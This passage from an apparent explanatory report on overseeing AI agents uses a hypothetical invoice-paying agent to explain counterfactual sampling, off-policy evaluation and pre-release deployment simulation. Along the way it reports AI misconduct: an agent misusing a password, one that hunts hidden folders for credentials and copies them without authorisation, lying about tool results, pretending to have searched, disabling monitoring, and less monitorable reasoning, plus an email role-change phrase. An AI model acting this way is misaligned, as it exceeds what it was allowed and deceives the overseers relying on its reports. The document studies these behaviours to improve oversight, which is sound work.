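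Chatzi and colleagues built a sampler of this kind for two open models. It saves the state of the random number generator at every step, so it can reuse the same random numbers after someone changes a word. In their illustration, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and sample afresh, the rest of the answer may be quite different. If we reuse the random numbers, the model writes that purple is the colour of lavender, keeping the form of the original sentence.

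Usually nobody has saved the random numbers used to generate a text. Ravfogel and colleagues showed how to draw random numbers that would have produced it and reuse them with a modified model. In one experiment, they edited GPT2-XL, an older language model, to place the Louvre in Rome. For each of 75 sentences in which the original model had put the museum in Paris, they generated a counterpart from the edited model. About 55% of the counterparts had the Louvre in Rome and 45% still had it in Paris, and many also differed in details unrelated to the city. An overseer could use the same method to see how last month's transcripts might have read under a new version of the agent.

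The Gumbel-max method is still a convention. Ravfogel and colleagues justify it partly by its long use in research on human choice, and say other methods are possible. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of students' writing, even uses the recovered random numbers as an adjustable control over how closely the new text resembles the old.

The convention can also preserve the agent's original token when that token's meaning has changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that counterfactuals of this kind always make the observed token more probable than it would be in a new run. In the example with A and B, a new run with the changed probabilities picks A 30% of the time, but the figure rises to 50% if we know that the program originally picked A. Suppose the agent chose option "B" from a menu, where B meant "hold the invoice". If we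 reorder the menu so that B means "pay", the method favours the letter B and therefore favours paying the invoice.

How much the choice of convention matters depends on the question. Suppose the chance of misuse on Tuesday was 1 in 1,000, and the stricter instructions would have halved it. If we treat the run as a single choice between misusing the password and leaving it alone, the Gumbel-max method gives a 50% chance that the misuse would have happened even under the stricter instructions. A sampler that assigned the random numbers differently could make that chance zero. The company could report that stricter instructions would certainly have prevented the misuse, or that they had a 50% chance of preventing it, and its data on the agent's conduct would support both statements equally well.

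The choice of convention hardly matters for a run in which nothing went wrong. Suppose the agent had a 0.1% chance of misusing the password and left it alone, and we ask what it would have done during an outage, when the chance is 10%. The answer is within about a tenth of a percentage point of 10% under every convention, because we learn almost nothing about the random numbers from an outcome that was almost certain. Most questions about situations that never arise are like this one or concern future runs, so the overseer needs only the probability.

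### Whether the agent has stable tendencies

A probability for one exact input is not very useful on its own, because the agent will almost never receive that input again. The overseer needs to know whether the probability stays about the same when the settings file has different notes around the password or the supplier writes more politely.

There is evidence that a learned model often has no definite answer to give. Joshi and colleagues report that models which looked perfectly reliable on the standard version of an instruction failed a substantial share of the time when the researchers paraphrased it, reordered it or added noise. Models' stated opinions can be just as unstable. Paul Röttger and colleagues found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models' answers to a political questionnaire changed with paraphrasing and with how the prompt pressed them to choose an option.

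Other work suggests that models do have coherent preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the choices were largely consistent, and more so in larger models. The test goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 modelled a choice as a comparison between two scores, each with some random noise added. A model's preferences are coherent if one set of scores predicts how often it picks each option in every pair. No such set exists if the model usually prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

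The two findings are compatible, because a coherent average can hide a strong effect of presentation. Suppose an agent chooses "pay now" over "ask a human" 90% of the time when "pay now" is listed first, and 10% of the time when it is listed second. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, which looks like indifference, even though the agent usually picks whichever option is listed first. An agent with coherent preferences between outcomes described in a sentence also may not act on them when it has a real task and real tools.

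If the company's instructions tell the agent to act as a cautious accounts clerk, that role is part of the agent the overseer is asking about. The agent isn't unstable just because it would behave differently as an aggressive negotiator. But if an email can assign the role, so that a message beginning "You are now acting for the treasurer" raises the misuse rate, the agent has no single tendency across the emails it might receive.

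An overseer can check for a stable tendency by testing several versions of the same situation and comparing the differences with what chance would produce. Suppose engineers write the password scene in 20 ways and run each one 500 times, and the agent misuses the password in 2% of all the runs. If the rate were 2% for every version, each would show about 10 cases of misuse, and nearly all would show between 4 and 16. If two versions show 100 cases each and the other 18 show none, the average is still 2%, but no version has a rate close to that. The engineers should then find out what those two versions have in common.

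The average rate across the 20 versions is definite even if the rates vary widely, but the overseer can use it to predict the rate in a twenty-first version only if the 20 rates are similar.

### What each kind of oversight needs

Investigating an incident is the main task that requires answers about single runs. The investigator needs the exact input, the seed and the software version, and has to replay the run on the same type of hardware with batch invariance switched on. LMSYS recommends its slower, repeatable mode mainly for this sort of work, debugging and reproducing results. The replay shows what the system did, but an investigator who also wants to say what the same run would have done under other instructions has to name the convention used in the report. Even a repeatable agent isn't predictable in every respect, because some limits on prediction apply to deterministic systems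 too.

To estimate losses or compare two versions of an agent, the overseer needs probabilities, not the outcome of each run. The agent's conduct can depend on wording, as long as the test cases are a fair sample of the real ones. If the test invoices are drawn at random from last year's 2 million, cases that are sensitive to wording will turn up about as often as they did in real work. So the finance director's question can have a definite answer even if the agent has no consistent attitude to passwords.

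Letting an agent work in new conditions is justified only if its behavior is stable. If the company takes on suppliers in another country, or lets the agent read a second shared drive, last year's invoices are no longer a fair sample of its work. Results from them carry over only to the extent that the agent behaves the same way when the details change. If its misuse rate varies from 0% to 20% depending on how a file is worded, the overseer has little basis for extending its access, however low the average was.

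## What records of past choices can show

The invoice company logs what its agent read, what it did and what happened next. Researchers use "counterfactual evaluation" to describe two things the company might try to learn from that log. One is what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, for instance whether fewer false invoices would have got through if it had sent every invoice to a human. The other is what the agent would have done if it had had different options, such as a working password. Statisticians can estimate consequences well, under conditions they can state exactly. Predicting choices from a log is much harder, especially when they involve an option the agent has never had.

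### Weighting the results of past actions

Suppose the agent handled 10,000 invoices, referring each to a human with probability 0.01 and otherwise dealing with it alone. The company is considering referring every invoice and wants to know what share it would then settle correctly. The log shows the result of a referral only where the agent made one. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem for websites and hospitals. A website can record whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it displayed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one.

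The solution is to count some logged results more than others. Let p(a|x) be the old policy's probability of action a given input x, and q(a|x) the new policy's. Under the new policy, the average result would be the sum, over all inputs and actions, of

(probability of x) × q(a|x) × (average result of a given x)

Multiplying and dividing by p(a|x) leaves this unchanged:

(probability of x) × p(a|x) × [q(a|x) / p(a|x)] × (average result of a given x)

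The first two factors now give how often that input and action occur together under the old policy, which is how often they turn up in the log. So we can average over the log, as long as we multiply each result r by q/p:

estimate = (1/n) × sum of [q(a|x) / p(a|x)] × r

This is the inverse-propensity estimator. The "propensity" is the old policy's probability of the logged action. (Testers use similar weights to estimate how often an agent produces very rare outputs.)

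If the new policy refers every case, its probability q of making the logged choice is 1 for a referral and 0 for anything else. Each logged referral gets a weight of 1/0.01, or 100, and every other case gets 0, so only about 100 of the 10,000 cases have a nonzero weight. If there were exactly 100 referrals and the company settled 95 of them correctly, the estimated share of cases settled correctly under the new policy is 95 × 100 / 10,000, or 95%.

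Here the company could have just averaged the 100 referrals. The weights matter when the old policy took an action more often in some cases than in others. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), the classic account of these methods, gives the example of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. But doctors had mostly used surgery for large stones, which are harder to treat. Surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Of the 357 patients with small stones, 87 had surgery, so each of them gets a weight of about 4.1. Of the 343 with large stones, 263 had surgery, and each gets a weight of about 1.3. With these weights, surgery succeeds 83% of the time and the other procedure 78%, the reverse of the raw figures.

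The correction works only if stone size was the only relevant difference between the groups. A doctor may also have considered how ill a patient looked without recording it. This is less of a problem for someone overseeing an AI agent, because a language model's choice depends on its input and the sampler's random numbers. If the company logs the whole input and the probability of the chosen action, a hidden influence is very unlikely.

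The company should record the probability of the agent's choice when the agent acts, because recalculating it later can introduce errors. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) recalculated the probabilities of logged responses under a copy of the model that had written them. Each response's weight, the ratio of its probability under the copy to its probability under the original, should have been 1. The weights varied so much that the data were only as informative as a sample 26% of their size.

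### Positivity

If the agent had referred invoices with probability 0, the log would contain no referrals and the weight would be 1/0, so the company couldn't estimate anything about referring. The estimator needs positivity, which means that every action the new policy might take had some chance under the old policy in the same situation. A positive overall rate isn't enough, because an agent that refers 1% of its invoices may never refer one above $50,000, and then its log has no information about referring large invoices.

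*Learning What to Skip* (2026) proves that when several AI components work in sequence, logs of complete runs can't show whether one of them is unnecessary, no matter how many runs are logged. The same logs could come from a system where skipping the component never makes the result worse or from one where skipping it spoils some of the results, so no method can tell from the logs which is true. To find out, an engineer has to skip the component in some runs or assume something about how the results with and without it are related.

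The company can calculate limits on how much the missing outcomes could change the result. Suppose 3% of invoices are above $50,000, the agent never referred any of them, and referral would settle 95% of the rest correctly. A policy of referring every invoice would then settle at least 92.2% correctly, if every large referral failed, and at most 95.2%, if every one succeeded. Bottou and colleagues build this sort of limit into their method by discarding cases with very large weights, then widening the range of possible answers to allow for whatever the discarded region might contain. They keep this uncertainty separate from the uncertainty due to having few cases, which is the only kind that collecting more of the same data reduces. Reducing the uncertainty about the discarded region requires changing how the agent acts.

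### Large weights, and a way to tame them

A probability of 0.01 satisfies positivity, but the estimate is still poor because the number of referrals will vary around 100 by chance. If there were 110 referrals and 105 ended correctly, the formula would give 105%, which is impossible. If the true figure is 95%, the standard error is nearly 10 percentage points.

One remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of cases, which gives 105/110, or 95.5%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Bottou and colleagues warn that this method gives wrong answers when the data leave some situations poorly explored. If the agent never referred large invoices, the formula would in effect apply the results from small ones to them.

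A doubly robust estimator starts from a prediction of each result and uses the log to correct it. If r̂ is the predicted result, then Dudík and colleagues' version is

estimate = average of { r̂ under the new policy + [q(a|x) / p(a|x)] × (r − r̂ for the logged action) }

Suppose the company guesses that referral settles 90% of invoices correctly. It would then expect 99 successes in 110 referrals, but it got 105. The correction is 100 × 6 / 10,000, or 6 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 96%. The standard error falls from nearly 10 points to just over 2, because the large weights now multiply only the errors in the guess. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are accurate. But where the agent made no referrals, there are no outcomes to correct the prediction, so the estimate is only as good as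 the guess.

Bottou and colleagues tested their approach on the search engine Bing, where an advertisement needs a minimum score to appear above the results. They multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, on 22 million pages of results over five weeks. By reweighting those pages, they estimated how many advertisements and clicks there would have been with a different minimum. A separate set of pages, where the minimum was actually about 18% lower, matched the estimates closely. The uncertainty grew sharply for minimums outside the range they had tried. The randomisation slightly increased the number of advertisements per page, but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

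### Why this is difficult with language-model agents

The Bing experiment varied one number, but an agent produces thousands of tokens over many steps. The weight for a run is the product of the ratios at every step, where each ratio is the new version's probability of taking the logged action divided by the old version's. If the new version is three times as likely as the old one to take each of ten logged actions, the weight is 59,049.

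*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard estimators on agents that answered questions, shopped on a simulated website and did household tasks in a text game. The weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Inverse-propensity weighting tended to rank the worse agents above the better ones, with an average rank correlation of −0.61, and the doubly robust estimator averaged −0.15. The researchers also trained a model on the logs to imitate the agents' surroundings and ran each new agent inside it, which gave an average correlation of 0.82. However, five of the six comparisons covered only five policies each, mostly one agent with varying amounts of random behaviour mixed in. A correct ranking also doesn't give the agents' actual success rates.

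Smoothing the weights doesn't solve the problem. A common check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which comes to 100 for the 100 referrals. Landesberg and Narayan used smoothing to raise it from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the weighted estimates still picked the better of two models only 47% of the time, no better than chance. The old model had rarely written the sort of text the new models usually write, so there was little relevant text in the log to reweight. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports a similar limit. Effective sample size helped identify risky logs but was a poor guide to which of 12 estimates from a single log to trust.

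Landesberg and Narayan had much more success generating new responses and scoring them with an automatic judge calibrated against a small set of more expensive labels. This method ranked pairs of models correctly 94% of the time, and adding the weighted log in a doubly robust estimator didn't improve that accuracy. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) also uses responses from the new model. It matches them by meaning with old responses that humans have graded, so it doesn't need the probabilities.

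Weighting may still work when the agent chooses from a short list. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats each turn of a coaching conversation as a choice of tool and style, not as a choice among all possible texts. This simplification is reasonable if the exact wording does not affect the result. The paper does not claim to measure the effect of a policy over a long conversation without bias. Bing users see the advertisements but not the scores behind them, so Bottou and colleagues similarly weighted by the probability of the displayed set of advertisements, and their estimates stayed precise over a wider range. In the invoice case, the money that leaves the account depends on whether the agent pays, holds or refers the invoice, not on how it reasons beforehand. The company could estimate the probability of each action by running the agent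 many times on the same input. It could also have an ordinary program refer 1% of invoices at random, so that the probability of a random referral is known exactly.

Sometimes the company can rerun the agent instead of reweighting its log. It can give a new version last year's invoices and see what that version does. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method, regenerating responses from logged conversations. But the company can't rerun the supplier, and the log doesn't show how the supplier would have replied to a different email. Reruns also help explain failures. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) recommends treating a cause inferred from a log as a hypothesis, then testing it by changing the suspected step and repeating the run several times, since one success could be luck.

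### Predicting a choice from other choices

All of these estimators take the new policy as given. They can estimate what would happen if the agent referred every invoice, but not whether the agent would do so. In the password case, the company already has a fair idea of what would happen if the agent misused the password, but it needs to know how likely the agent is to do that.

Economists infer people's preferences from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Suppose an AI agent puts a doubtful invoice on hold when it could have paid or queried it. If its preferences are consistent, it will also put the invoice on hold when the only alternative is to pay. This predicts its choice from a set of options that nobody has seen it face, but both options were in the earlier set.

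For an agent whose choices are partly random, we need a rule about probabilities. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive weight, and that the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all the available options. If an agent chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, we can set their weights at 60 and 40, since only the ratio matters. Now add a new option, C. Its weight could be anything:

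| Weight of C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 39.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 900 | 6% | 4% | 90% |

All three rows fit the agent's past choices equally well. After 2 million choices between A and B, the company would know the ratio of their weights very precisely but nothing about the weight of C.

Luce's rule can be used to predict choices involving a new option, C, once the agent has chosen repeatedly between C and one familiar option. Suppose A has a weight of 60 and B has a weight of 40. If the agent picks C over A a quarter of the time, C has a weight of 20. With all three available, the agent would then pick A 50% of the time, B 33% and C 17%, and we can work this out without testing C against B. With 20 options there are over a million possible menus, but comparing 19 pairs would be enough to determine all the weights.

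Luce's rule implies that adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The usual counterexample is a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. If the city adds an identical blue bus, the rule predicts that the commuter will choose each of the three options a third of the time, but the commuter would presumably still drive half the time.

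Language models are not bound to follow the rule, even though softmax has exactly this form. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that a model's scores for its possible next tokens work like the utilities in a standard economic model of choice. But this holds only within one prompt. According to *Prism-1* (2026), a rule that satisfies Luce's axiom has to score each option without regard to the others. Adding an option changes a language model's prompt, and that can change every score.

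*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested whether adding an option changes the odds between the original two. It used almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option on a list. Every type of added option changed the odds. Even an irrelevant option that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically changed them by a factor of about 1.2. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer lowered the right answer's average probability only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's rule predicted about 0.49. An ordinary language model with all the options in its prompt was much less stable. Its odds typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, enough to turn a 60–40 split into 80–20 or 36–64. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the problem, but it then chose the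 right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

The rule can also fail because the data mix different situations. Suppose the agent always chooses A for 60% of invoices and B for the other 40%. If C replaces A in half of the first group and is never chosen in the second, the shares become 30% A, 40% B and 30% C, so A falls behind B. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found signs of this when language models judged competing answers. A new answer took votes mainly from the one most like it, but the effect shrank in comparisons within the same prompt.

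A password in the agent's prompt could therefore affect the agent's behavior even if the agent never used it. For example, the password might change how often the agent pays invoices without checking them.

### Assumptions that reach a new option

To predict the share of an option the agent has never had, we can assume that its value depends on features it has in common with familiar ones. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and the standard deviation of that return. They assumed that an investment's value is

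V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the average return, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures how much the model dislikes risk. Suppose a model's choices imply that β is 2. An investment with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% is then worth 0.025, and one with 12% and 20% is worth 0.011. A third, with 8% and 12%, is worth 0.038, so we can predict that the model would prefer it to both others without ever having offered it.

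All twelve models were risk averse, to varying degrees. They almost always ranked the investments consistently, but adding an inferior option could change how strongly they preferred one of the original two. The formula is therefore better at predicting which investment a model prefers than how often the model will choose it. Buchanan and Foster caution that the risk preferences they measured may not apply to other kinds of decisions.

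The invoice company could describe the agent's options by speed, cost and chance of error. Using the password would also be unauthorised, and if every option the agent has ever had was authorised, the company can't tell from the log how much authorisation matters to the agent. The method can predict choices among new combinations of familiar features, but past choices leave the weight of a new feature as unconstrained as the weight of C.

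### Randomising, and when not to

If the log lacks an action or an option, the company can introduce it in a random selection of cases. It can refer some invoices at random to learn what referrals achieve, or offer the agent a new option on some invoices at random to learn what it would choose. Because chance decides which invoices are affected, the difference in results can't be due to those invoices having been unusual.

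Referring 1% of 2 million invoices means 20,000 referrals a year, or $100,000 if each costs $5 of someone's time. Offering a real password with 1 invoice in 1,000 means 2,000 offers a year. If each misuse costs $50,000, the loss would be $1 million at a misuse rate of 1%, and $100 million if the agent misused every password. The company can't calculate the expected loss in advance, because the loss depends on the misuse rate, which the company is trying to find out.

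The company could offer one password at a time and stop at the first misuse. That limits the loss to $50,000 if the company notices at once and the agent can't do more damage with a single password. Randomising is too dangerous if either condition fails and the company couldn't absorb the loss, or if the loss would fall on people who haven't agreed to the risk. Dudík and colleagues note that researchers comparing medical treatments often use existing records for ethical reasons. Bottou and colleagues thought some advertising policies weren't worth trying because those policies were known to encourage fraud.

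A company could also randomise something milder, such as the agent's payment limit. It could vary the limit between $8,000 and $12,000, much as the Bing researchers varied their minimum score, and see whether the agent checks invoices less carefully when it can pay more. This would show how the agent behaves within that range. It would show much less about what the agent would do with a password that removes the limit altogether, partly because $12,000 is far from unlimited and partly because the agent would have permission to use the higher limit. A dummy password would be a closer test.

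## Running the agent in a reconstructed situation

An overseer who can't experiment on live work can recreate past situations and run the agent in those. OpenAI does this before it releases a new ChatGPT model, and calls it deployment simulation. It takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes one of that model's replies and everything after it, and has the new model write the reply instead. If 200 in every 100,000 of the new replies misstate what a tool returned, OpenAI forecasts that the new model will do this at about the same rate after its release.

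Most safety tests can't provide a forecast like this, because they use prompts chosen to provoke failures. Williams and colleagues, who tested the method at OpenAI, report that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 5.7% of the company's difficult prompts about hate, but that only 0.039% of its replies in real use contained hateful content.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues start by picking user messages at random from an earlier model's traffic. They keep each message together with the conversation that led up to it, which they call a prefix, and have the new model write one reply. The forecast is the sum, over all prefixes, of

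(share of the prefix in the old model's traffic) × (probability that the new model misbehaves in its reply)

The real rate after release is the same sum, computed with the new model's traffic. Because the new model writes the replies, the forecast avoids the weights that make estimates from logs so unreliable. It still relies on people bringing similar conversations to both models, and on the new model behaving in the simulation as it does in the live service.

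Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers write a grading instruction for each kind, old or new, and don't change it afterwards. Another model, GPT-5, uses these instructions to grade the simulated replies and, after the release, a sample of real ones. If the instructions could change, the researchers could improve a forecast by changing what counts as a lie after seeing the real traffic.

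The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The study included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, all traffic from other companies' software, and any conversation with an attached file. A company's invoice agent would probably be excluded on at least two of these grounds, so the study's main accuracy figures don't describe such agents.

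Each simulation covers a single reply. The earlier replies in the conversation still come from the old model, and the new one might not have written them. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

### How close the forecasts came

The study compared the forecasts with two methods that take fewer resources. One is to assume that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one. The other is to use OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which come from real traffic and previously led a model to misbehave. These prompts cover only nine of the categories.

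When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where both methods applied (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation got 84% of such changes right. Part of the gap between the methods comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six misses. No model gave an unsafe reply to any test prompt in that category, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

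The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of model and category, so the simulation can distinguish common misbehaviours from rare ones. The rates could still be wrong, because the correlation could be 1 even if every forecast were ten times too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a more useful figure, a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7.

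Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much further out. These are rates per 100,000 replies from Williams and colleagues:

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
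| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall sharply, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. With an error of that size, the invoice company could expect to lose $10,000 a year to misused passwords and actually lose $210,000.

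Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. The researchers scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the number of cases they later counted. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. A few common misbehaviours strongly affected the average. The simulation scored much better on lying about tools and worse by about as much on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

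Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so it was hard for the simulation to predict them better than the old rates did. The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed by less.

An overseer can't use that distinction directly, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change. The overseer can see only that a forecast differs from the old rate. On the published figures, eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight were right about the direction. It is fairer to compare simulations of both models, because a flaw that affects both equally then cancels out. Williams and colleagues predicted directions this way. OpenAI did the same in the system card, or safety report, that it published with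 GPT-5.6 Sol, where it forecast a fall of about 30% in false claims to have completed work.

### What the researchers predicted in advance

Researchers preregister a study by filing their predictions and scoring method before they can know the outcome. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when people had already been using the model for weeks. These forecasts were still blind to the outcome, because nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

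One of their three preregistered hypotheses was that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates. The p-value for this was 0.64 with the March forecasts and 0.20 with the April ones. The team then found that they had miscopied the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error had made the old rates look like a worse guide than they were, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.66.

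The researchers also predicted that the simulation would estimate rates better than the challenging prompts. It was more accurate in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. But they don't count this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the challenging-prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, even though the correction improved those estimates.

The last hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned conduct in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. Misconduct at that rate would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations the researchers sampled, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The audit found nothing new, which supports the hypothesis only if, as the researchers assumed, the audit reliably detects anything that appears at least 10 times.

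One piece of evidence suggests that a simulation can reveal a new response to a familiar situation. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later ran their audit on a simulation of that model. The old conversations contained no examples of calculator hacking, but they did contain the requests that led GPT-5.1 to do it. However, this misbehaviour was common, and the researchers already knew it existed.

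### Unfaithful setups and changing users

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation differs from the live service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for each misbehaviour:

- A: the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to old GPT-5.2 conversations in the simulation, which is the forecast
- B: the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to its own users' conversations in the simulation
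- C: the real rate after release

Only the conversations differ between A and B, and only the setup differs between B and C. The total error is the product of the two:

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

The errors can cancel. If the setup halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast is exactly right by luck.

The setup caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect setup, the biggest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service's, and they have since corrected this. This is fairly good news, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't stop users from changing their habits.

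Calculating B requires conversations that people have had with the new model, so engineers can't do it before the release. But they can simulate the old model on its own past conversations and compare the result with what it actually did. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and found a median error of a factor of 1.5. In some categories, the error was too large to plausibly be due to chance.

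Improving the simulation can also make earlier forecasts impossible to check. OpenAI published estimates for GPT-5.5 before releasing the model, but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those estimates with the real rates. An overseer who plans to upgrade a simulation should keep the old version running until the outcomes are known.

The conversations themselves caused smaller errors, but they changed more than one might expect. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than it changed between that model and the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. This variation suggests using the most recent conversations available, whereas the study drew on a longer period. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results all come from successive models in one series, so the results are not evidence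 that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

None of these comparisons can detect a fault in the grading, because the same graders count misbehaviour in the simulation and in real use. If they miss half of all lies in both, the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are half the true ones. To detect some kinds of deception, the graders have to read the reasoning that the model writes before it replies, and this reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder for a monitor to work out what the model is doing.

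### Rebuilding the agent's surroundings

A chat reply depends mostly on the text before it, but an agent's next turn can include hundreds of tool calls, whose results depend on files, servers and databases that may have changed since the original run. Rebuilding all of these exactly is often impractical. Connecting an unreleased agent to the live systems is dangerous because the agent could leak data or delete files.

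Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' responses. If the agent asks to read a web page, this tool simulator writes what the page would probably have contained. The simulator was unconvincing with no other information, so the researchers showed it the original run, which let it return the same result when the agent made the same call. They also gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands. It could look up the results of similar calls in other conversations, and it had read-only access to network services.

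The test of the simulator used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. Another model was shown a real run and a simulated one in random order and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart.

An agent can act differently in two runs that look equally real to a judge, so comparing misbehaviour rates is a more direct check. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, most types of misbehaviour appeared about as often as in the real runs. The company's announcement describes the agreement as only just within the margin of error.

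OpenAI used the tool simulator to estimate that GPT-5.5 would take seriously misaligned actions in 0.01% of cases, the same rate as GPT-5.4. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the simulation. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its employees' real use of the model, so the simulation had predicted the change correctly. In that study, the judge picked the simulated run as real 42% of the time. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figure may be lower because the judge was better, not because the simulation was worse.

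One of the real incidents closely resembles the invoice case. An employee had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running, but the job could no longer read its files. The agent searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. Nobody had authorised it to look for credentials or move them.

This sort of search is hard to simulate. Suppose an earlier agent had the same task and gave up when it couldn't read the files. The record of its run wouldn't show what was in the hidden folders. If the new agent opens those folders in a simulation, the tool simulator can look up their contents if its copy of the original files includes them. Otherwise it has to make up the contents, including whether there are any credentials for the agent to find and misuse. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less helpful when the new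 model takes a very different path.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because only a developer has its users' private conversations. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats.

Williams and colleagues had three models reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the results with the models' real rates of misbehavior. The average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat results also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. Outsiders usually can't see OpenAI's data or a model's private reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from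 the graders raised the average error for misaligned conduct from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the real rates. But in the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when few people used ChatGPT as an agent. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting.

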